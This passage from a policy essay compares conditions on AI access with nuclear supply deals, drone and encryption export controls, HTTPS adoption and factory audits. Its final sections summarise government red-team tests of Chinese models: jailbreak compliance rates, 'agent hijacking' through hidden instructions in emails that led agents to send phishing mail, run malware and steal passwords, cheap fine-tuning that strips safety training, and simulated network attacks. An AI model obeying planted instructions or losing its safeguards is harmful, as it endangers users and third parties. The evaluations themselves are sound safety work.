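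Supporters of the U.S.-Saudi nuclear deal say that if the United States doesn't help Saudi Arabia, Russia or China will, with fewer conditions. Saudi Arabia has asked Russian, Chinese, French and South Korean companies to bid for its first two power reactors. The deal would also keep the United States involved for 30 years, and AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026) predicts that it would give Washington more influence over the Saudi programme. The Arms Control Association replies that neither Russia nor China has supplied Saudi Arabia with enrichment technology, and that the Nuclear Suppliers Group has since 2011 required buyers of that technology to have an Additional Protocol or a regional equivalent. Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear company, also prefers to sell reactors with fuel for their lifetime, so it would lose business if Saudi Arabia made its own fuel. Competition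 is therefore a decent reason to relax the terms for reactors but a poor one for offering enrichment.

On 8 December 2026 the Senate voted 50–49 against taking up a resolution to block the deal (Al-Monitor, *Senate rejects bid to block US-Saudi nuclear deal*, 2026). The deal was on course to take effect that month. Saudi Arabia got these terms by waiting for an American government that wanted the sale more than the conditions.

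### Did the bargain prevent weapons?

Researchers disagree about whether civilian nuclear help makes countries more likely to develop nuclear weapons. *Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann 2009) found that countries that received such help were more likely to seek nuclear weapons and to get them. Even training scientists or supplying a research reactor raised the risk. But countries that already wanted a bomb may have sought civilian help as a first step, which makes it hard to tell how much the help itself contributed.

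In a companion paper, *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side* (2009), Fuhrmann analysed more than 2,000 agreements signed between 1950 and 2000 to see why suppliers offered help. He found that they mostly had strategic reasons, such as strengthening an ally, and he found very little sign that they favoured countries with good non-proliferation records. Giving countries a benefit because they are friendly doesn't encourage them to act safely, and the AI diffusion rule's three groups of countries had the same problem.

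Nicholas Miller, a political scientist at Dartmouth, reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017). Countries that had nuclear power, or were building it, were not significantly more likely than others to seek weapons. Among countries that did seek them, those with nuclear power were not significantly more likely to succeed. Miller argues that a power programme makes a bomb technically easier to build but also attracts foreign intelligence agencies and gives the country more to lose from sanctions. Few countries have ever sought a bomb, so a study like this could miss a moderate effect. Miller and Fuhrmann also measured different things, since Fuhrmann counted agreements that never led to a power station. A country with only a research reactor and some trained physicists has gained relevant skills without having much to lose from sanctions.

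Miller's *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) provides the best evidence for leverage. The threat of sanctions has deterred countries from starting weapons programmes since the late 1970s, when Congress made that threat credible. Sanctions rarely stop a programme that is already running, which makes them look less effective than they are.

Suppose ten countries are tempted to build a nuclear bomb, and eight of them depend heavily on the United States. The threat of US sanctions deters those eight. The other two go ahead, and neither gives in when the United States imposes sanctions. A historian who looked only at imposed sanctions would find that they failed both times, although the threat had deterred eight of the ten countries. Figures on AI account closures have the same flaw, because they leave out the users whom the threat of closure deterred.

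Nearly a dozen countries started nuclear weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple have done so since, according to Brown University's profile of Miller. Dependence on the United States was strongly correlated with not starting one. South Korea and Taiwan gave up programmes they had already begun.

Some of this would have happened without the threat. Many dependent countries also had American military protection, so they had less need for a bomb, and many more countries joined the NPT in the same decades. But South Korea and Taiwan faced dangerous neighbours and gave up their weapons programmes anyway, so I still give the threat much of the credit. They stood to lose American military and economic support, which was worth far more than reactors and fuel, or anything an AI provider could withhold.

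### Building it at home

Scott Kemp, a nuclear scientist at MIT, doubts that technology controls still work. Kemp's *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014) examines centrifuge development in twenty countries and concludes that nearly all states could now build a basic 1960s centrifuge without foreign help or controlled materials. Nextgov (2014) reported that fourteen countries had managed it with minimal technical and human resources. Existing controls would not have stopped them, and a secret centrifuge plant is very hard to detect.

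Kemp argues that the technology needed for a bomb has stayed the same while countries' abilities have grown. Controls on a fixed technology therefore get weaker every year, even if nobody breaks the rules.

Kemp and Miller can both be right. If nearly every country could build centrifuges but only nine have nuclear weapons, most of the others must be holding back for reasons other than a lack of equipment. Kemp therefore wants policy to focus more on why countries want the bomb.

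### When suppliers compete

Eliza Gheorghe argues in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (2019) that buyers get easier terms when suppliers compete, because they can play one off against another. The great powers can restrain this competition only if they are willing to cooperate. Gheorghe expects this restraint to be strongest when one power dominates and weakest when several compete, especially if they see each other as military threats. The theory fits France's role in the 1970s and the Saudi deal well. The Soviet Union is a partial exception, because it had its own reasons to keep the bomb from spreading and so joined the suppliers' group during the Cold War and backed tough rules.

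*The Rise of the Autocratic Nuclear Marketplace*, by Nicholas Miller and Tristan Volpe, examines how Russia, and to a lesser extent China, gained reactor sales as American and other democratic suppliers lost ground. This shift weakens the United States' ability to set terms, since a country that buys a Russian reactor doesn't need an American agreement. It doesn't necessarily lead to more nuclear weapons, because a buyer whose Russian reactor comes with Russian fuel is just as dependent on Russia as it would have been on an American supplier.

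Washington can still influence some of its competitors' nuclear sales. The Congressional Research Service's *Prospects for U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Energy Cooperation* notes that another country's exports might need American consent if they contain American technology. American chips could give Washington similar influence over AI developers elsewhere, although that influence would weaken as China's own chips improved.

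### Armed drones

The United States long treated large armed drones much like missiles. Under the Missile Technology Control Regime, founded in 1987, member suppliers were supposed to refuse almost all exports of systems that could carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. The United States sold armed drones to a few close allies, beginning with Britain, and turned down Jordan, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. All three instead bought drones from China, which isn't a member of the regime.

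Turkey is a member of the Missile Technology Control Regime, but its TB2 drone carries only about 150 kilograms, far below the regime's payload limit. Turkey developed its own drones partly because it couldn't buy armed American ones, and it has since sold the TB2 to dozens of countries. In 2020 Canada stopped selling Turkey cameras for the TB2 after Azerbaijan used the drones in its war with Armenia. A Turkish company supplied a replacement, and exports kept growing.

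From 2015, the United States required buyers of its drones to promise to follow the laws of war and not to use the drones for unlawful surveillance or unlawful force against their own people. These promises could affect only the countries it was willing to sell to. In 2020, it relaxed its reading of the missile rules for slower drones, partly to compete with China.

In *Who's Prone to Drone?* (2022), Michael Horowitz, Joshua Schwartz and Matthew Fuhrmann studied which countries acquired armed drones between 1994 and 2019. They found that non-democracies became much more likely to acquire them after China started exporting them around 2011. So China's exports most benefited the governments that American conditions were most meant to restrain.

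China would probably have entered such a profitable market anyway, but American refusals to sell drones gave it customers who had money and no better offer. The Chinese drones weren't always good substitutes, and Jordan put its Chinese drones up for sale in 2019, but they were good enough for Jordan to do without American approval for several years.

### Satellite navigation and encryption

Until May 2000, the American military deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate, and it could have denied the signal to a whole region. Europe never lost GPS, but the risk of losing it helped motivate Galileo, Europe's own system, which began service in 2016. China approved its own system, BeiDou, in 1994 and completed it, with global coverage, in 2020. Chinese accounts often mention missiles that went off course near Taiwan in 1996, supposedly because of lost GPS signals. That incident may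 have added urgency to the already approved project.

Most new phones now use several satellite navigation systems at once. The United States has kept nearly all its GPS users, but it can no longer threaten Europe or China with the loss of satellite navigation. An AI provider would lose its power to threaten customers with a sudden cut-off in much the same way if they had a tested backup. Europe and China took about two decades to build their navigation satellites, while an insurer can test a second AI model in a few weeks.

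Encryption was much easier to replace. In the early 1990s American law classed strong encryption as a weapon, and companies could generally export only products with keys of up to 40 bits. An attacker can break such encryption by trying all 2⁴⁰ (about 1.1 trillion) keys. A French student did this in 1995 in eight days, using about 120 workstations and a few larger machines. Trying every 128-bit key would have taken 2⁸⁸ times as long.

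Foreigners could get strong encryption despite US export controls. PGP, a free American program, had spread over the internet since 1991, and its supporters later exported the source code legally as a printed book, which people abroad scanned back into computers. In 1999, researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. The US government had offered to let companies export somewhat stronger products if they planned a way for officials to recover the keys, but this condition gave foreign customers another reason to buy elsewhere. The government dropped most of the controls in 2000.

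The controls also made ordinary people, such as bank customers, less safe. Many websites and browsers still supported the weak export versions of encryption 15 years after the government dropped the controls, and researchers showed in 2015 that attackers could trick them into using one.

### How AI compares

Suppliers did best when they agreed on the conditions of supply, customers couldn't quickly find a substitute, someone could check compliance, and the benefit was worth keeping year after year. AI does badly on supplier agreement and scarcity of substitutes, has mixed prospects on checking compliance, and could do well on lasting benefit.

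The closed-model providers could probably agree on conditions if the US government required it. But the developers of Chinese open-weight models can now undercut everyone else, as France could among nuclear suppliers in 1975. France accepted the other suppliers' conditions after 17 years, once its interests had changed. Beijing might agree sooner to a narrow rule, such as blocking help with biological weapons, because an attack could kill Chinese people too. Beijing has much less reason to help American companies make a Portuguese insurer review its claims.

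Substitutes also arrive much faster in AI. The suppliers' group took 18 years to agree on all-site inspection, whereas the best open-weight models trail closed ones by ten months at most. It helps that frontier AI, unlike Kemp's centrifuge, keeps improving, so a customer that always wants the best model has to keep coming back. But a particular dangerous ability, like the centrifuge, stays the same while others catch up. If a closed model can now help a criminal break into a hospital's network, an open one will probably be able to do so within a year, however much better the closed models have become by then.

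This problem is worse for AI because models are easier to copy than nuclear technology. A country that obtained centrifuge designs still had to find special materials and build thousands of machines. Anyone who obtains a model's weights can copy them as easily as the encryption program PGP, although running the largest models takes expensive hardware.

A provider is in some ways better placed to inspect than the IAEA, because every request passes through servers that it or its cloud partner controls. But it can't see what a customer does with other models, just as inspectors in Saudi Arabia will see only the covered sites. If Anthropic requires human review of refused claims, the insurer can send just those claims to an open-weight model and keep Claude for everything else, at almost no cost.

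The nuclear suppliers addressed this problem with the 1992 rule. The AI equivalent would require the insurer to have a person review every refused claim, whichever model recommended the refusal. The insurer could no longer avoid the condition by moving some of the work to another provider, so it would have to comply or give up Claude altogether. But this would be a bigger burden and would require audits of the insurer's own records. Many customers would reasonably object to a supplier that wanted to govern their dealings with its competitors.

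AI providers have an advantage over nuclear suppliers because they can easily withdraw hosted access. The United States can demand its reactors back after a nuclear test, but nobody has worked out how to recover them from an unwilling country. An AI provider can close an account in minutes and restore it the next day, so it can respond to a small violation with a small penalty. A government can also cut off access for its own reasons, as the June 2026 controls on Anthropic's models showed. Tarapur's operators could keep their reactors running while India looked for another source of fuel, but a company that loses a hosted model has to stop work at once unless it already has a replacement.

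## What platforms and product standards achieved

Web encryption is probably the clearest case of a few firms, mostly American, spreading a safety practice worldwide. Browser makers got nearly all browsing encrypted in about five years without a treaty, while nuclear suppliers took 18 years to agree on one important condition.

### How browsers decide whom to trust

When a policyholder visits the Portuguese insurer's website from a café, HTTPS, the secure version of the web's basic protocol, encrypts the traffic so that nobody else on the network can read or change it. The browser also checks that it has reached the insurer and not an impostor. The insurer's site proves this with a certificate signed by a certificate authority, an organisation that checks who controls a web address. The browser accepts the certificate only if that authority is on its list of trusted ones.

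Browser makers draw up these lists themselves. According to The Chromium Projects' *Apply for Inclusion* (2025), Google adds and removes authorities "at its sole discretion", and an authority has to offer Chrome's users more value than risk. The choice matters because any authority on the list can usually vouch for any website, as *Beyond OS Trust Stores* (Tolley, Morse and Crandall, 2026) explains. In 2011 hackers broke into the Dutch authority DigiNotar and issued themselves certificates for Google's sites, which someone then used to spy on people in Iran. Browser makers removed DigiNotar from their lists, and it went bankrupt within weeks.

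Removing an authority punishes it but doesn't help anyone spot a false certificate, so engineers developed Certificate Transparency. *Mission Accomplished?* (Amann, Gasser and colleagues, 2017) describes it as a way to make the authorities auditable. An authority sends each new certificate to public logs, which return signed timestamps, and the browser rejects a certificate that lacks them. The insurer can then search the logs for certificates in its name that it never requested. Chrome has required logging for all new certificates since 2018. If an authority refused, most of the world's internet users would see an error page on its customers' websites, so nearly every public website's certificate is now logged.

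The logs also allow milder penalties than removal. In July 2026 Chrome's staff told the Spanish authority Firmaprofesional that some of its certificates broke a rule to keep website certificates separate from other kinds, according to Mozilla Bugzilla (2026). Chrome said it would reject certificates the authority issued after 30 September, dating them by the logs' timestamps, which the authority can't backdate. This gave websites with older certificates time to find another supplier. Firmaprofesional decided not to seek an exemption and said it would ask browsers to remove it. Browser makers also keep adding conditions. Mozilla's *Improving Transparency and Assurance in the Web PKI* (2026) announced rules, in force since July, that require authorities to make their operations easier for outsiders to understand and audit.

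### What moved websites to encryption

The early figures below come from *Measuring HTTPS Adoption on the Web* (Felt, Barnes and colleagues, 2017), and the last row comes from *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025).

| Measure | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Top 100 sites (excluding Google's) that use HTTPS by default | 24% (February 2016) | 44% (February 2017) |
| Top million sites that offer HTTPS | 30% (April 2016) | 40% (February 2017) |
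| Top million sites that use HTTPS by default | 5% (April 2016) | 10% (February 2017) |
| Pages that Chrome users load over HTTPS | 30–45% (2015) | 95–99% (around 2020) |

Browser warnings can't explain most of the early growth in HTTPS. Chrome and Firefox began warning people about entering passwords or card numbers on unencrypted pages in early 2017, just as Felt and colleagues' measurements end. Chrome didn't label all unencrypted pages "Not secure" until 2018. Some sites may have switched early because they knew the warnings were coming, but other factors also contributed.

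Felt and colleagues credit the growth among top sites to public demand and to new browser features that work only on encrypted sites. Those features were a benefit for complying rather than a threat. For smaller sites, they credit publishing platforms such as Squarespace, which added support for encryption, and Let's Encrypt, which issues free certificates automatically. Let's Encrypt opened to the public in late 2015 and had more than 20 million active certificates by January 2017. Mozilla helped found it and Google helped fund it. Browser makers therefore helped cut the cost of complying (c in the earlier rule) to almost nothing before they put much pressure on sites.

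Google had also ranked encrypted sites slightly higher in search since 2014, but called this only "a very lightweight signal". In the US government, a White House order drove the move to HTTPS. 18F's *Tracking the US government's progress on moving to HTTPS* (2017) found that federal sites had overtaken the private sector in HTTPS adoption after the order.

Local conditions also mattered. In February 2017, Chrome users on Windows loaded 63 percent of pages over HTTPS in the United States but only 36 percent in Japan and 29 percent in South Korea. Poverty doesn't explain the gap, since India's share was slightly higher than Germany's.

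Nobody has cleanly separated the effects of these causes. My guess is that free certificates and publishing platforms caused most of the early growth in encryption, and that warnings mattered more after 2017, for sites whose owners could have encrypted them cheaply but hadn't bothered.

HTTPS adoption has largely stalled since 2020. Thompson and colleagues note that many of the remaining sites use an unencrypted address only to redirect visitors to an encrypted one, so visitors never see a warning. They announced that from October 2026 Chrome would ask users for permission before their first visit to any public site without HTTPS. In a trial, the median user saw fewer than one warning a week. Google could set this strict condition because nearly all sites already met it. In 2015 the same rule would have interrupted people constantly, and many would have turned it off or switched browsers.

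Browser makers have another advantage over AI providers. The insurer can move its claims assistant from Claude to another model, but it can't make its policyholders give up Chrome. A website's alternative to meeting Chrome's conditions is losing most of its visitors, so A is close to zero. AI providers don't control their customers' access to the public, though app stores and retailers do, as Amazon showed when it removed AI toys.

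The condition is also narrow. HTTPS protects a connection from eavesdroppers, but it doesn't ensure that the site's operator is honest. A criminal running a fake bank site can get a free certificate as easily as a real bank can.

### Governments that wanted their own authorities

In 2019 Kazakhstan told its citizens to install a state certificate that would have let officials read their encrypted traffic. Apple, Google and Mozilla blocked the certificate in their browsers, even on devices whose owners had installed it. Kazakhstan had no widely used browser of its own.

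In March 2022, after the certificate authorities DigiCert and Thawte began dropping sanctioned customers, the Russian government launched its own, according to Mediazona (2026). TechRadar's *Russia creates its own TLS certificate authority to bypass sanctions* reported that only the Yandex and Atom browsers trusted it at first. Adoption was slow, partly because people suspected the state's motives, and the banks moved to GlobalSign, a Japanese certificate authority.

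That option closed in 2026. New rules from the CA/Browser Forum, where browser makers and certificate authorities agree on standards, took effect on 4 May. They effectively required authorities to screen applicants against American and European sanctions lists, according to TechRadar's *Russian websites could soon be easy pickings for hackers* (2026). In June GlobalSign began revoking Russian companies' certificates, which threatened 15,000 to 20,000 domains. The banks then moved to HARICA, a Greek academic authority. By July some Russian sites no longer opened in Chrome or Safari, and the government was urging people to install the state certificate, according to Meduza's *‘It’s safe, and it won’t affect your device’* (2026).

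Anyone who installs the Russian state's root certificate gives the state a way to impersonate any website without setting off a warning. The state also controls inspection equipment inside Russian internet providers, so it could read traffic on a large scale. *HTTPS Interception* (2025) describes the Yandex browser's trust in state certificates as a precondition for such interception.

The certificate has also spread through apps. Tolley and colleagues found it in 28.6 percent of the 1,394 apps they analysed from RuStore, Russia's alternative to Google's app store. Among the 100 most popular apps, those containing it accounted for 81.4 percent of downloads. Dozens of apps had the same file in the same place, so many developers probably got it from shared code. The study doesn't show that the apps rely on the certificate or that anyone has used it to intercept traffic.

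For four years, Russia's banks had used a foreign certificate authority that would still serve them. Sanctions drove them out, not browsers' security rules, and a bank can't escape sanctions by making its website more secure. The CA/Browser Forum had built its shared rules for security, but the same system was then used to enforce foreign policy.

The European Union objected to browser makers having discretion over which certificate authorities to trust. In a revision of eIDAS, its digital identity law, it proposed making browsers accept certificates from authorities approved by EU governments. Hundreds of security researchers signed an open letter in 2023 warning that a browser might then be unable to remove an authority that helped a government spy on people. Supporters replied that a few American companies shouldn't decide whom Europeans can trust online. The law adopted in 2024 requires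 browsers to recognise the certificates and display the owner's identity, but it also says they remain free to choose how they secure the connection. The EU thus used legislation to gain some say over which authorities browsers trust, without building its own browser. Kenya would be unlikely to gain the same influence this way.

### Huawei without Google

Losing access to a platform can also push a company into building its own. In May 2019 the US government restricted exports to Huawei, then the world's second-largest maker of smartphones. Huawei could still use the open-source core of Google's Android operating system, but its new phones lost Google's app store, Maps, Gmail and YouTube. That August it launched its own operating system, HarmonyOS. In *Huawei's HarmonyOS maintains lead over Apple iOS in China*, Shen describes it as an Android alternative for the Chinese market.

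HarmonyOS overtook Apple's iOS in China during 2024, fell behind again in late 2025 when the iPhone 17 sold well, and has since recovered. In the third quarter of 2026 it had 22 percent of smartphone sales in China and 5 percent worldwide, according to Counterpoint Research (2026). China buys a little under a quarter of the world's smartphones, so HarmonyOS's sales there account for nearly all of its worldwide share. TechInsights' *Global Smartphone Installed Base Forecast by Operating Systems for 88 Countries* forecasts that HarmonyOS will stay confined to mainland China.

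Losing Google's apps mattered little to Chinese customers, because China already blocked most of Google's services and people there used WeChat, Alipay and Chinese app stores. In Portugal, losing Google Maps or YouTube made a phone much worse.

App developers made the difference larger. Suppose a HarmonyOS version of an app costs $200,000 a year to maintain and each user brings in 50 cents a year. The developer needs 400,000 users to break even. The Star's *Huawei's HarmonyOS on more than 55m phones* (2026) reports that HarmonyOS was on more than 55 million phones by April 2026, so an app used by 1 percent of their owners would have 550,000 users and make a profit. In a country with 100,000 such phones, an app that every owner used would still lose $150,000 a year. Developers won't write apps for that country until more people there buy the phones, which customers won't do without the apps.

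Besides losing Google's apps, Huawei lost its supply of advanced chips to American export controls in 2020, and HarmonyOS grew after the company found a way to make phones with Chinese-made chips. Still, the case suggests that a country can replace a platform if it has a huge market and already has most of what it needs to build a new one. Switching AI models requires less, because customers can often do it by changing a web address and retesting. Building a new frontier model may be as hard as building a phone operating system, but adopting someone else's model is far easier.

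### The Brussels Effect

Governments can also spread rules through the products that foreign companies sell in their markets. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, calls the EU's success at this the "Brussels Effect". The effect requires a large market, stricter rules than those elsewhere, and officials able to write and enforce them. It also requires that the companies' customers can't easily escape the rules and that making separate versions of the product is costly.

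Suppose a separate version for the rest of the world costs a company D a year, and compliance adds k to the cost of each of the n decisions its product makes outside Europe. The company will sell the European version everywhere if:

nk ≤ D

Suppose n is 1 million and D is $200,000. Automatic record-keeping at 1 cent a decision costs $10,000, which is less than D, so the company keeps it on worldwide. Human review at $5 a decision costs $5 million, which is more than D, so the company provides it only in Europe, even if it works perfectly there.

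In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Siegmann and Anderljung applied these conditions to the EU's proposed AI Act. They thought companies would probably extend some of its rules for "high-risk" systems worldwide, especially for medical devices, some software for managing workers and some legal technology. They expected less of this for credit scoring and government systems, whose markets are more regional. They also thought other countries would copy parts of the law, and that China was more likely to do so than the United States.

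Their main prediction is still untested because the high-risk rules don't apply yet. In July 2026 the EU postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. Given that delay, a company deciding in 2024 whether to redesign its product for Europe was better off waiting.

The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models, which Siegmann and Anderljung discussed only briefly, took effect in August 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code of practice that explains how to meet them, while Meta refused. The duties should also have effects outside the EU, because a developer that tests a model for dangerous abilities before selling it in Portugal will have tested it for customers in Kenya too. But the three companies were already running such tests, so it's hard to say how much the law added.

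There are also signs that regional rules can lead companies to withhold products from a region instead of applying its standards worldwide. In 2024 Meta's licence for its Llama models that handle images excluded companies based in the EU. Meta blamed regulatory uncertainty.

Evidence that other governments have copied the EU's AI rules is mixed. South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, puts extra duties on "high-impact" systems, much as the EU's AI Act does on high-risk ones. California passed a law in 2025 that requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. It overlaps with the EU's code but grew largely out of an earlier California bill. The Brussels Effect for AI looks real but smaller and slower than Siegmann and Anderljung expected.

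### A standard that spread through trade

Private standards can spread the same way. ISO 14001 requires an organisation to set environmental goals, put people in charge of them and check its own procedures, but it sets no limit on pollution. *Racing to the Bottom?* (Prakash and Potoski, 2006) studied 108 countries over seven years and found that trade encouraged companies to adopt the standard if companies in their country's main export markets had adopted it.

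Liston-Heyes and Heyes found substantial publication bias in this research (*Is there evidence for export-led adoption of ISO 14001?*), so the true effect may be smaller than the published estimates.

Adopting a standard also doesn't always reduce pollution. *Global Private Regimes, Domestic Public Law* (Potoski and Prakash, 2014) found that certification reduced sulphur dioxide emissions in countries with lax environmental rules but had no effect in strict ones, presumably because companies there were already cutting emissions. Certification didn't reduce water pollution in either group. Potoski and Prakash argue that companies concentrate on the pollution people can see. Under an AI management standard, customers could similarly concentrate on improving the parts of their work that an auditor or journalist would notice.

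### Why factory audits often changed little

After scandals in the 1990s, Nike and other brands wrote codes of conduct for their supplier factories and sent auditors to check compliance. The brands had leverage as buyers rather than sellers, but they faced much the same problem of checking behaviour at a distance.

Locke, Qin and Brause (2006), in *Does Monitoring Improve Labor Standards?*, used Nike's own records on more than 800 suppliers in 51 countries. Of the 763 factories that Nike had graded at least twice, 42 percent kept the same grade, 36 percent got worse and 22 percent improved. Average scores on a more detailed audit rose from 0.65 to 0.70 between the first and second visits, but that audit relied more on documents, and only 117 factories had been through it twice.

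Dependence on Nike didn't make factories behave better. Other things equal, a factory that made everything for Nike scored about 9 points out of 100 lower than one that made almost nothing for it, though the gap halved when Locke and colleagues accounted for region. One explanation they offer is that a factory with several customers faces pressure from all of them. The finding gives reason to doubt that an AI provider's most dependent customers will be the most careful.

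Factories scored higher when Nike's staff visited more often, even excluding visits by compliance staff. Locke and colleagues suggest that production staff helped these factories schedule work and improve quality, which reduced the last-minute rushes that lead to long hours. Factories that had supplied Nike for longer scored slightly worse, which may be because Nike had become stricter about choosing new suppliers.

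Hewlett-Packard's audits show which practices move most easily. Distelhorst, Locke and colleagues (2015), in *Production goes global, compliance stays local*, compared suppliers' first and last audits between 2005 and 2009:

| Practice | Compliant at first audit | Compliant at last audit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Restricted substances in the product | 50% | 84% |
| Occupational health and safety | 39% | 58% |
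| Working hours | 22% | 30% |
| Wages and benefits | 57% | 57% |

There was no comparison group, so audits may not have caused all of these gains. The largest gain was for restricted substances, such as lead in solder. A laboratory can test a circuit board for lead, but inspecting a finished laptop can't show how many hours its assembler worked. Hewlett-Packard also had its own reason to insist on limits for lead, because since 2006 the EU has banned most electronics that contain it.

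A supplier's location predicted its compliance better than repeated audits, training or Hewlett-Packard's power over it. From one audit to the next, compliance with industrial hygiene standards rose from 44 to 100 percent in Mexico and fell from 28 to 25 percent in China. Toffel, Short and Ouellet found a similar pattern in 31,915 audits across 43 countries. Codes of conduct worked best where governments had made binding commitments to protect workers, the press was free and campaign groups were active. Private conditions on AI access may therefore have the least effect in countries with the weakest rules, where their supporters most hope to use them.

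Locke concludes in *The Promise and Limits of Private Power* (2013) that private codes need government enforcement, technical help and a fairer split of the costs. Brands often caused the violations they complained about. Their auditors told a shoe factory to limit overtime, but their buyers changed the design without extending the deadline. A factory that expected to lose the contract the following year had little reason to pay for better scheduling. Locke told a seminar that the parties had to share "the benefits and costs" and learn to work together over time, according to The Regulatory Review's *Despite Corporate Efforts, Labor Standards Remain Stagnant* (2014).

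### AI practices that resemble encryption

Encryption spread because it had four advantages that shorter working hours in shoe factories lacked. It cost almost nothing, browsers could check it automatically on every visit, the same certificate worked everywhere, and almost everyone wanted it.

Account security is the AI practice most like encryption. A provider could refuse requests from any business account that lacks two-step login or hasn't changed its access key in a year. Its servers could check this automatically, the same rule could apply in every country, and customers also want to keep thieves out of their accounts. Automatically recording an AI agent's actions and marking generated images so that other software can recognise them are similar, although a customer can remove the mark. Testing a model before release also spreads easily, because all the developer's customers get the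 same model.

Human review of refused claims is much more like factory conduct. It costs money on every claim, the provider can't see it, and the insurer would often prefer to skip it. The provider also has mixed motives, since its sales staff tell the insurer that AI will save labour while its usage policy requires the insurer to keep paying reviewers. Testing an assistant on the insurer's own claims has the same problems. So does reporting incidents, because a customer that reports honestly looks worse than one that stays quiet.

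A provider can only partly ensure that policyholders are told AI played a part. It can have the model add a notice to every draft letter, but the insurer can delete the notice before posting the letter.

Providers could make some of the harder practices more like encryption by doing part of the work themselves, as Let's Encrypt did. For example, Anthropic could give insurers a free review screen that shows the claim first, asks the reviewer for a decision, and only then reveals the model's recommendation. Insurers wouldn't have to build their own, and the screen would automatically record how often the reviewer and the model disagreed. A reviewer in a hurry could still click through without reading, but the timings would tend to show this, which is more evidence than Nike's auditors had.

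## Are the alternative models less safe?

The safety of the model a customer switches to depends on which one it chooses, though critics of access conditions assume that customers who leave end up with something less safe. The Portuguese insurer would get similar refusals and a similar rule on human review if it switched from Claude to an OpenAI model. If it downloaded a Chinese model instead, it would lose some protections and keep others.

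Those protections come from the model's safeguards, its developer's practices, the law, and anyone who can monitor what the customer does. One safeguard is training the model to refuse some requests, and this training is part of the weights that people download. Developers also screen requests and answers with filters, but these are separate programs on the developer's servers, so people who download the model don't get them.

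| Where the customer goes | Trained refusals | Separate filters | Who can monitor use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Another American provider | Yes | Yes | The provider or its reseller |
| A Chinese developer's API | Yes | Depends on the developer | The developer |
| An open-weight model on a rented cloud | Yes, unless someone removes them | Only if the host or customer adds them | The host |
| An open-weight model on its own machines | Yes, unless someone removes them | Only if the customer adds them | Only the customer |

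An insurer in Portugal must follow Portuguese law whichever AI model it uses. A Kenyan ministry is subject to fewer AI rules, so it loses more protection when it switches to a model that doesn't carry its old provider's conditions.

### DeepSeek in 2025

In September 2025 the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published tests of three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. It compared them with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4, on 19 benchmarks. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

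CAISI also tested "agent hijacking", in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. Agents built on the same DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely to follow the hidden instructions as those built on American frontier models. In a simulated workplace, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole passwords.

For the insurer, hijacking matters more than jailbreaks. Its staff won't ask for malware, but its claims assistant reads emails from strangers. Suppose 20 of those emails a year contain hidden instructions, and an American model obeys 1 percent of them. It would be hijacked about once every five years. A model that obeyed 12 times as often would be hijacked more than twice a year.

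In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Hartford accuses American officials of conflating DeepSeek's app, which sends users' prompts to servers in China, with its downloaded weights, which a customer can run without sending data anywhere. The complaint is fair about privacy, but it doesn't explain the jailbreak and hijacking results.

CAISI has an interest in the outcome. Its official tasks include representing American interests abroad and ensuring that the United States dominates international AI standards. Howard Lutnick, who later signed the June 2026 export order, presented the tests as showing why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". This is a reason to be wary of small differences in the results, but the gap between 94 percent and 8 percent is large.

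### A better result for Z.ai

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), published nine months later, is more favourable to the Chinese model. It is also a fairer comparison for this purpose, because CAISI tested the American models' safeguards with filters on, as the public gets them. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 from downloaded weights without adding filters, as a customer hosting the model might.

GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 malicious hacking requests, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. None of the 31 public hijacking attacks worked on it. When CAISI's software searched for new attacks tailored to each model, GLM-5.2 resisted them longer than other open-weight models did, but not as long as the closed American ones.

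The model was less likely to refuse requests that didn't sound malicious. CAISI gave it ten tasks that involved writing working attacks on known software flaws, over as many as 300 turns each, and the model never refused. It also answered sensitive biology questions far more often than the American models did, though less often than other Chinese models. The biology result is probably more worrying, because people can't be protected from a biological attack as easily as software can be patched.

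An August commentary by CNAS (2026) called Chinese safeguards "consistently weak" and urged the United States to "degrade China's AI developers". "Consistently" is too strong now that GLM-5.2 is available. An insurer that moved its claims assistant from Claude to GLM-5.2 would take on somewhat more hijacking risk, but far less than if it had moved to DeepSeek in 2025.

All these results are for models that nobody has tampered with. Gomes cites experiments in which retraining a model on ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents, undid its safety training. One of the models was GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model that OpenAI let customers retrain through its API, so the weakness isn't unique to open weights. But OpenAI can inspect the training examples and close the account, while no provider can inspect or block the retraining of a downloaded copy. The safeguards of an open-weight model are therefore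 only a minor obstacle to criminals.

### Kimi K3 and the missing safeguards

In July 2026, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3, a few days before Moonshot was due to publish the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 scored 32 percent on a test of browser flaws but never managed the test's most serious kind of attack. GLM-5.2 had scored 24 percent.

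The testers also had K3 attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the attack once in ten attempts. The most capable American models reached step 28.5 on average, and the two most reliable ones finished six and seven times out of ten. Real networks are harder to attack because, unlike the simulated one, they have people defending them.

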